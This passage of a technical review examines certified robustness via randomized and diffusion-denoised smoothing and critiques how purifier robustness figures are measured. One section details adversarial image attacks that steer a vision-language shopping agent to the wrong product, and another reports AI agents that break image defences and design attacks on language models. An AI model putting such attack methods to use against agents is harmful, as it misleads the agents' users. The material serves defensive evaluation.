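4. If p is above 0.5, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

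If 9,000 of 10,000 copies agree, p is about 0.89 and the certified radius is 0.31. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images for which the procedure returns the correct label with a radius of at least r. Abstentions count as errors.

### Why the certificate does not cover a single run

The table continues the example with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9.

| ℓ2 size of the attack | Lowest possible chance that one run gives the original label | Vote over unlimited runs |
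|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | Unchanged |
| 0.1 | 81% | Unchanged |
| 0.2 | 68% | Unchanged |
| 0.3 | 53% | Unchanged |
| 0.4 | 38% | May change |

At a size of 0.3, the certificate still guarantees the majority vote, but a single run could be wrong almost half the time, and the chance that ten runs are all correct could be as low as 0.2%. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on majority-vote robust accuracy with enough runs, but it gives much less information about single-run or worst-of-N scores.

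DiffPure first adds Gaussian noise and rescales the image. A vote over many DiffPure runs would therefore qualify for a certificate, but the usual single run per image does not.

A deployed system can only take a vote over a finite number of noisy copies of an image. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the vote counts for the top two labels are too close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied and the system often abstains.

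### Denoised smoothing

An ordinary classifier performs poorly on very noisy images, so p is low and the certificate is weak or absent. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a trained denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier.

This denoiser has an easier task than the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues, because it only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, whose distribution is known, and need not recognise adversarial perturbations. Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. Their best training objective on CIFAR-10 was for the classifier to give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. This worked better than matching pixels, much as Liao and colleagues had found.

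With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. Training the denoiser on substitute classifiers, as a customer of a commercial image-labelling service would have to, gave 31%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 rose from 7% to 56%. One of the denoisers was DnCNN, the network that Boytsov and colleagues later used to hide gradients from PGD.

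Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. They find the diffusion time t at which the model expects the right amount of noise,

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t},$$

multiply the noisy image by √α_t, and run the model once to estimate the clean image directly. An ordinary classifier then labels the estimate. Neither network needs any retraining.

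They found that a single denoising step gave more accurate labels than the usual step-by-step process, which adds fresh noise at each step and tends to introduce false details. A sampler that adds no fresh noise did better still, raising one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

The table gives their certified accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each.

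| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Adding more noise allows larger radii to be certified but lowers accuracy at small radii. Papers usually quote the best figure in each column, such as 71.1% at 0.5 and 29.5% at 2.0, although no single system achieves both. The zeros occur because the number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the largest radius is about 3.2σ, or 0.80 when σ is 0.25.

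On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 76.7% at a radius of 0.25, and 79.3% after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most later work starts from this design. The table compares three ImageNet results from 2025 with the version of diffusion denoised smoothing that each paper used as a baseline.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Baseline at 0.5 | Baseline at 1.0 |
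|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on difficult noise | 74% | 64% | 68% | 59% |
| Denoiser and classifier merged into one network | 64.0% | 51.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% |
| Noise level chosen for each image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 64.4% | 52.4% |

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figures. A diffusion model never estimates the noise perfectly, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues use a procedure like PGD to search for noise that makes this mismatch especially harmful, then fine-tune the classifier on the results. But they tested certification on only 100 ImageNet images, so the two gains over the baseline are six and five images. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, their method certified 46.6% at a radius of 1.0, compared with 42.8% for their fine-tuned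 baseline.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to label noisy images directly. The network beat their baseline and took 1 minute 41 seconds to certify an image, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for the baseline. A good certificate therefore doesn't require a separate denoiser, though one is convenient for protecting an existing classifier.

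The third method, from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The certificate is valid only out to the distance from the image within which σ is provably constant. The paper reports a gain of 17.1% over an earlier method of this kind at a radius of 1.0, but its table shows that the ordinary pipeline with σ fixed at 0.5 did better at every radius up to 1.5. The new method's advantage over that pipeline is at 2.0, where it certifies 17.0% and the pipeline certifies nothing.

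The baselines differ from one another and from the 71.1% of 2022, partly because the papers use different classifiers and noise levels. Comparisons within each paper are therefore more reliable than a ranking across papers. The average certified radius, another common summary, is even less reliable. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius.

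Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) also extend the guarantee beyond labels in *Feature-Space Smoothing*. They put a denoiser in front of a fixed image encoder, of the kind that supplies images to a language model, and certify that an attack cannot change the encoder's averaged output by more than a stated limit.

### Bracketing the true robust accuracy

For the same smoothed pipeline, norm and radius,

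$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Suppose the procedure certifies the correct label for 60 of 100 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and an attack limited to the same radius makes the vote wrong on 25 others. The true robust accuracy on the 100 images is then between 60% and 75%, because the remaining 15 are undecided. A stronger attack can lower the upper limit, and more noisy copies or a better proof can raise the lower limit.

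The evaluator only needs to attack the 40 uncertified images. Attacking a few certified ones is a useful check, since a success within the radius would almost certainly mean a mistake in the code. The evaluator must treat abstentions the same way in both measurements.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack give lower and upper limits on the same robust accuracy only if both are measured in the same setting. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 1.74, more than five times the radius of 0.32 in the example. That radius covers every ℓ∞ change only up to about 1.5/255. Carlini and colleagues certified 76.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, while DiffPure keeps 40% to 50% under attack at 8/255. If these were limits on the same accuracy, the lower limit would exceed the upper one, which is impossible.

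*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of the same numerical value. It correctly calls this a consistency check, not a proof. The two accuracies also have different denominators, because the attack accuracy excludes inputs that the model misclassified before the attack.

A certificate can cover the whole ℓ∞ budget, but the resulting lower bound is weak. Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, just large enough to include every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255. DiffPure could not certify that radius even by taking a majority vote over noisy copies of each image. Its usual noise corresponds to a σ of about 0.17 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so even if 100,000 copies all received the same label, the certified radius would be only about 0.64.

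### Cost, small radii and what the proof buys

Critics of smoothing object that it needs thousands of runs per image and covers only small changes. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 copies of each, takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Some diffusion-based methods are much slower. Lei and colleagues needed 52 minutes for one image with a method that denoises in several steps and takes repeated votes.

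This much computation is reasonable for a one-off evaluation, because a thorough attack on a purifier also takes a lot. At the speed Carlini and colleagues report, one graphics card can process 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image in about two minutes. Li and colleagues' attack on DiffPure ran the diffusion model four times as often per image and also needed backpropagation. The computation matters more in a deployed system that has to certify every input.

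*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the number of model runs by replacing the certificate with a test calibrated on a sample of unlabelled images. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the test approved 56.11% of images with one extra run of the model, while ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% with 1,950. The guarantee is that, on average, the test will wrongly approve at most 5% of future inputs, meaning it approves them even though an attack has changed the label. There is no guarantee for any particular image.

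The objection about small changes is harder to answer. A larger radius requires more noise, which destroys detail the classifier needs, and rotating an image or covering part of it usually moves it far outside any certified radius. A pipeline may also be robust on images it cannot certify, so a low certified accuracy is not evidence that the pipeline is weak.

A better attack cannot overturn a certified lower bound. DiffPure's reported robust accuracy fell as attacks improved, but the 49% accuracy that Cohen and colleagues certified in 2019 is still a valid lower bound for their model. This relies on the proof and code being correct, and the certification has at most a 0.1% chance of failing on each image. Researchers can check the proof by machine, as Sun and colleagues did for theirs in the proof-checking language Lean.

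## Judging a published robustness figure

Certified bounds are weak at the perturbation budgets used to test most purifiers, so published figures usually come from attacks. The reader therefore has to judge how thorough the attack was. Three papers from 2026 show what to look for. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) tests a deterministic purifier. *NADD* reports a record for a diffusion purifier on ImageNet. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* puts purifiers in front of an AI agent that shops on web pages.

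| | PurSAMERE | NADD | Agent purifier (DC-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main figure | 67.9%, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.23%, ImageNet, 4/255 | 57.5%, shopping pages, 64/255 |
| Attacker has | Both networks and the seed | Both networks | Both networks |
| Gradient | BPDA with the identity | Full | Exact, with checkpointing |
| Scoring | One run, no randomness | Not stated | Scores averaged over 4 runs |
| Sample | 1,000 images | 512 images | 60 pages |
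| Checks for masking | Classifier-only attack, more steps | None presented as such | Longer attack on 20 pages, four budgets on 10 |

### A deterministic purifier tested with BPDA

PurSAMERE searches near the input for an image that a denoising network handles well. It adds noise to a candidate image x and measures how badly the network estimates that noise:

$$R(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\big\|\xi+\sigma\,s(x+\sigma\xi)\big\|_2^2.$$

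Here ξ is Gaussian noise, σ sets its size, and −σs is the network's estimate of ξ. The purifier reduces R over 232 steps, lowering σ from 50 to 0.01, and cannot move the image more than a set ℓ2 distance. The noise comes from a fixed seed that the attacker knows, so the score does not vary by chance and one run per image is enough.

The table gives Hoang and colleagues' results on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for three distance limits.

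| Distance limit | Clean | Classifier-only PGD | BPDA, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

With the largest limit, 200 steps of BPDA on 1,000 images left accuracy at 67.9%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The attack seems to have converged, but it was following an approximate gradient.

Robust accuracy under BPDA rises by 21 points as the purifier is allowed to change the image more. The purifier may be removing more of the perturbation, but the identity that BPDA substitutes for it in the backward pass also becomes a less accurate approximation as the changes grow. DISCO's accuracy rose similarly with extra copies, yet an attack with exact gradients reduced the accuracy of a single copy to 0%.

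#### Whether exact gradients were possible

Hoang and colleagues did not report an attack with exact gradients. They explain that the purifier is not readily differentiable, because it clips values and runs an optimisation loop. Neither is a complete barrier. Clipping has a derivative almost everywhere, and an attacker can differentiate the loop one step at a time. For a plain gradient step of size η, the Jacobian is I − η∇²R, where

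$$\nabla^2R=2\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[J_s^{\top}J_s\big]+2\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r_i\,\nabla^2s_i\Big],\qquad r=\xi+\sigma s.$$

$J_s$ is the network's Jacobian. If the network is piecewise linear, the second term vanishes but the first remains, so exact gradients would differ from BPDA's, unlike those of the original energy-based purifier of Hill and colleagues.

PurSAMERE actually takes its steps with the optimiser Adam, whose first update moves every pixel value by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. That update has almost no useful derivative, so exact gradients could be partly masked too. An attacker could keep the real purifier on the forward pass and use a version with plain gradient steps, or fewer of them, on the backward pass. Anyone rebuilding the purifier would need the original code, because the paper's text lowers Adam's learning rate from 0.1 to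 0.001 while its pseudocode raises it.

The computation looks feasible. Each purification takes 232 steps, and each step computes two gradients, both averaged over four noise samples, so it needs 232 × 2 × 4 = 1,856 forward and backward passes through the network. A 200-step attack would need about 371,000 passes per image and would also have to differentiate through them. That is probably several times the work of Li and colleagues' exact attack on DiffPure, but manageable for 100 images. Square's 5,000 queries would take over 9 million passes per image.

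#### The comparison with other purifiers

Hoang and colleagues compare 67.9% for their purifier, PurSAMERE, with 42.2% for DiffPure, and their table labels both attacks as BPDA. But they took the DiffPure figure from Li and colleagues, who used exact gradients. *NADD* lists DiffPure at 81.45% under BPDA, which is higher than PurSAMERE's figure, but that attacker did not know DiffPure's random draws. Neither comparison shows which purifier is more robust.

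The PurSAMERE paper describes accuracy under the known-seed attack as "a reliable lower bound". This accuracy should be lower than accuracy under the same attack without the seed, but a better attack could reduce it further. The result therefore shows only that at most about 68% of test images are robust at 8/255. Evaluations using BPDA have overestimated the robustness of several diffusion purifiers by 33 to 44 percentage points, and an error of that size would put PurSAMERE's robust accuracy at 24% to 35%. An exact-gradient attack on 100 images would be the most informative next test.

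### A record that depends on AutoAttack

NADD adds far more noise than DiffPure, dozens of times as much on CIFAR-10 and about four times as much on ImageNet. Noise at the higher level would normally erase the object in the image. To prevent this, NADD pulls the image back towards the input during the early denoising steps:

$$x_{\text{new}}=(1-w)\,D+w\,(x+u).$$

D is the result of an ordinary denoising step, x is the input, and u is a random offset with an ℓ2 length between 0.75 and 1. The correction stops once the noise level falls below a threshold, and the remaining steps only denoise.

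With 38 or fewer denoising steps, NADD's designers could backpropagate through the whole purifier. On CIFAR-10 they ran 200 PGD steps with 20 EOT runs per step, a much stronger test than PurSAMERE's. For each setting, the table compares NADD with the adversarially trained network that did best under AutoAttack. All use the same classifier architecture.

| Budget | Defence | PGD | AutoAttack | Lower of the two |
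|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | NADD | 59.52% | 71.09% | 59.52% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 66.01% | 63.38% | 63.38% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | NADD | 85.30% | 81.03% | 81.03% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Adversarial training | 85.05% | 78.80% | 78.80% |

Under the ℓ∞ budget, NADD leads by almost 8 points if AutoAttack is the only test, but trails by about 4 if each defence's score is the lower of its AutoAttack and PGD results. AutoAttack was stronger than PGD against every adversarially trained network in the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, but weaker against every purifier under the ℓ∞ budget. Under the ℓ2 budget, NADD keeps a small lead with either scoring method. But its designers chose a different stopping threshold for each norm, so no single version of NADD has both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robust accuracies.

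The ImageNet record of 44.23% was measured with AutoAttack alone. The experiment description mentions a 20-step PGD attack on ImageNet, but the results table omits it. If PGD lowered accuracy by 11.6 points more than AutoAttack, as it did on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy would be about 33%, below the 39.11% of the best adversarially trained network in the same table. The gap on ImageNet could be quite different, so the PGD result is needed to judge the record.

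#### How it scores random runs

*NADD* does not explain how it scores an image that receives the right label in one run and the wrong one in the next. It reports an average over seven seeds, with one purification per prediction, which suggests a single-run score. But it does not state whether an error during the attack's search counts as a successful attack, or whether the evaluators retested the final images with new random draws. Counting such errors would make NADD look weaker than it is.

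The designers could resolve this if they saved the attacked images. Purifying an ImageNet image takes 1.08 seconds, so scoring 512 images with 50 new draws each would take under 8 hours on one graphics card.

The spread across seeds also understates the uncertainty in the result. The paper reports 44.23% ± 0.67, about 2 points above the previous record. All seven seeds used the same 512 images, so the ± figure leaves out error from the choice of images, which is about 4 points. The earlier record comes from another paper, and the two defences may have been tested on different images, so a 2-point lead is too small to establish a new record.

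#### What the gradient has to include

The abstract states that NADD does not rely on gradient obfuscation, but the paper does not report a query attack, a longer attack or results over a range of budgets to support this. With the published settings, w is above 0.85 at every correction step, assuming the noise schedule goes no higher than 80, the usual maximum for this kind of diffusion model. More than 85% of each corrected image therefore comes directly from the input plus its random offset. If the attack code treated this direct contribution as a constant, it would lose most of the gradient, as happened with MimicDiffusion.

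In the NADD paper's own experiments, robust accuracy fell almost to zero when the correction ran to the end, which is some evidence that the attack worked. A finite-difference check with fixed random draws would show whether the gradient is complete. After that, the most useful test is PGD with EOT on the same 512 ImageNet images, continued until accuracy stops falling. The NADD paper also calls for tests against attackers who specifically target the noise and correction.

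### What a leaderboard covers

RobustBench's rules exclude all three kinds of purifier discussed here. NADD and the agent purifiers use randomness, while PurSAMERE is deterministic but runs an optimisation loop on every image. The rules are sensible, because a leaderboard needs one automatic attack that works reasonably well on every entry, and AutoAttack often fails on purifiers like these.

An AutoAttack score is a model's accuracy against four fixed attacks at one norm and budget. The evaluation doesn't require an attack designed for the particular defence, so even an eligible model whose entry was accepted could have an undiscovered weakness. An ineligible model's score is only a record of its accuracy against those four attacks. It should not be ranked beside the scores of adversarially trained networks, which are much closer to those networks' accuracy under stronger attacks.

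Designers who want a comparable figure can still report an AutoAttack result. They should say which version they ran, since the version for randomized models omits the Square attack, and report the result of their strongest other attack alongside it.

### Purifiers for a shopping agent

The agent in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. It receives a page with five product cards and must choose the product named in the search box. The attacker alters the photo on one wrong card to make the agent choose it. The changes are visible at a budget of 64/255, but two people identified the products in 200 altered photos at least as accurately as in clean ones, so the correct choice stays clear.

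The table gives the accuracy of three purifiers on 60 pages. DC-4 is a diffusion purifier that adds more noise where the model's attention is strongest. DC-4⁺ adds more noise than DC-4 to the rest of the page. The third uses the same noise level everywhere.

| Purifier | Attacker does not know it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4⁺ | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Single noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |

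The adaptive attack has strengths. It backpropagates exactly through every denoising step, tries both a pixel-level and a low-frequency perturbation on each page, and includes the best image found without knowledge of the purifier. The researchers scored the results with fresh random draws. Scoring them again with 32 new draws changed accuracy by at most 2.6 points.

#### Convergence

The attack ran for only 60 steps. On 20 pages, the researchers extended it to 180 steps and added a restart with another version of PGD. DC-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.0%, and the single-level purifier's fell from 95.0% to 80.0%. The 15-point drop amounts to three pages, and its 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 30 points. Even 180 steps may be too few for this purifier.

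These starting accuracies are oddly high. DC-4 labels only 90% of clean pages correctly, so if it scored 97.5% under attack, either the 20 pages were unusually easy or the researchers selected them in some way. They may have continued the attack only on pages that had survived it. In that case, the single-level purifier's accuracy on all 60 pages would fall from 50.8% to about 43%. If the drop applied to every page, the accuracy would be about 36%. Both estimates are uncertain because the paper doesn't explain the selection.

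#### Masking and the chance level

For the masking check, the researchers attacked 10 pages at four budgets.

| Budget | DC-4 | Single noise level |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 16/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 24/255 | 75% | 75% |
| 128/255 | 30% | 35% |

DC-4's accuracy rises at 24/255, which should not happen under a perfect attack, but the rise is small and could easily be chance. The flat accuracy up to 24/255 could mean that gradients are misleading near the original image, or that the purifiers really erase small changes. The check also omits 64/255, the perturbation budget used for the main results.

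An agent that guesses among five cards is right 20% of the time, and with only 10 pages, 30% and 35% are both compatible with guessing. In ordinary image classification, a budget of 128/255 lets the attacker turn the whole picture grey, which forces the classifier to guess. In this task, the attacker controls only a wrong card and the photo of the right product stays intact, so 20% is not the level that a perfect attack should reach. When the researchers blanked a wrong card's photo, the undefended agent still chose correctly on 93.5% of pages, compared with 21.0% when they blanked the right card's photo.

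A perfect targeted attack would make the agent choose the wrong card every time, so accuracy would be 0%. The attack clearly works at 128/255, but the check does not show how close it comes to the best possible attack. A better control would raise the budget to 1 and paste a second photo of the requested product onto the wrong card. The agent would then have two equally good choices and be right about half the time, so if a PGD attack at that budget left accuracy well above 50%, the attack would be faulty.

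The results support the claim that these purifiers are harder to attack than JPEG compression, which kept only 8.3% under an adaptive attack. They do not show which purifier is best. DC-4⁺ has by far the highest accuracy against an informed attacker, but neither check included it. Its lead over DC-4 grows from less than 2 points to 23 when the attacker knows the purifier. The extra noise may provide real protection, or it may have slowed an attack that was already too short. Continuing the attack on DC-4⁺ for all 60 pages would be the most informative test.

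### Evaluations run by AI systems

AI systems can now do part of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of 51 published image defences and counted a defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half its clean accuracy. The best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made 22 of the defences differentiable and broke 11 (about 21%). It never found a fix when a defence masked its gradients. In the conference version a few months later (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the best combination of agents broke 37%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what AI systems can do in late 2026. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

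### A reporting template

A reader could answer most of the questions above from one short table in each paper.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Result | Dataset, norm, budget on the original input, and clean and robust accuracy over all test images |
| Pipeline | Every operation from stored image to label, including resizing and rounding, with code and weights |
| Attacker | Access to each network, the random draws and the seed, and any limit on queries or repeated submissions |
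| Gradient | Exact, from a shorter purifier, or BPDA, with the result of a finite-difference check |
| Attack | Losses, steps, step size, restarts and EOT runs, and accuracy after doubling the steps and the runs |
| Scoring | Runs per image, the rule for combining them, whether the draws are new, and clean accuracy under the same rule |
| Sample | Number of images, how the evaluators chose them, and the margin of error |
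| Comparison | The classifier without the front end, and rival defences under equally strong attacks |
| Masking checks | Classifier-only and query attacks, several budgets including the main one, and the planted-example score |
| Saved images | The attacked images, so that others can score them again |
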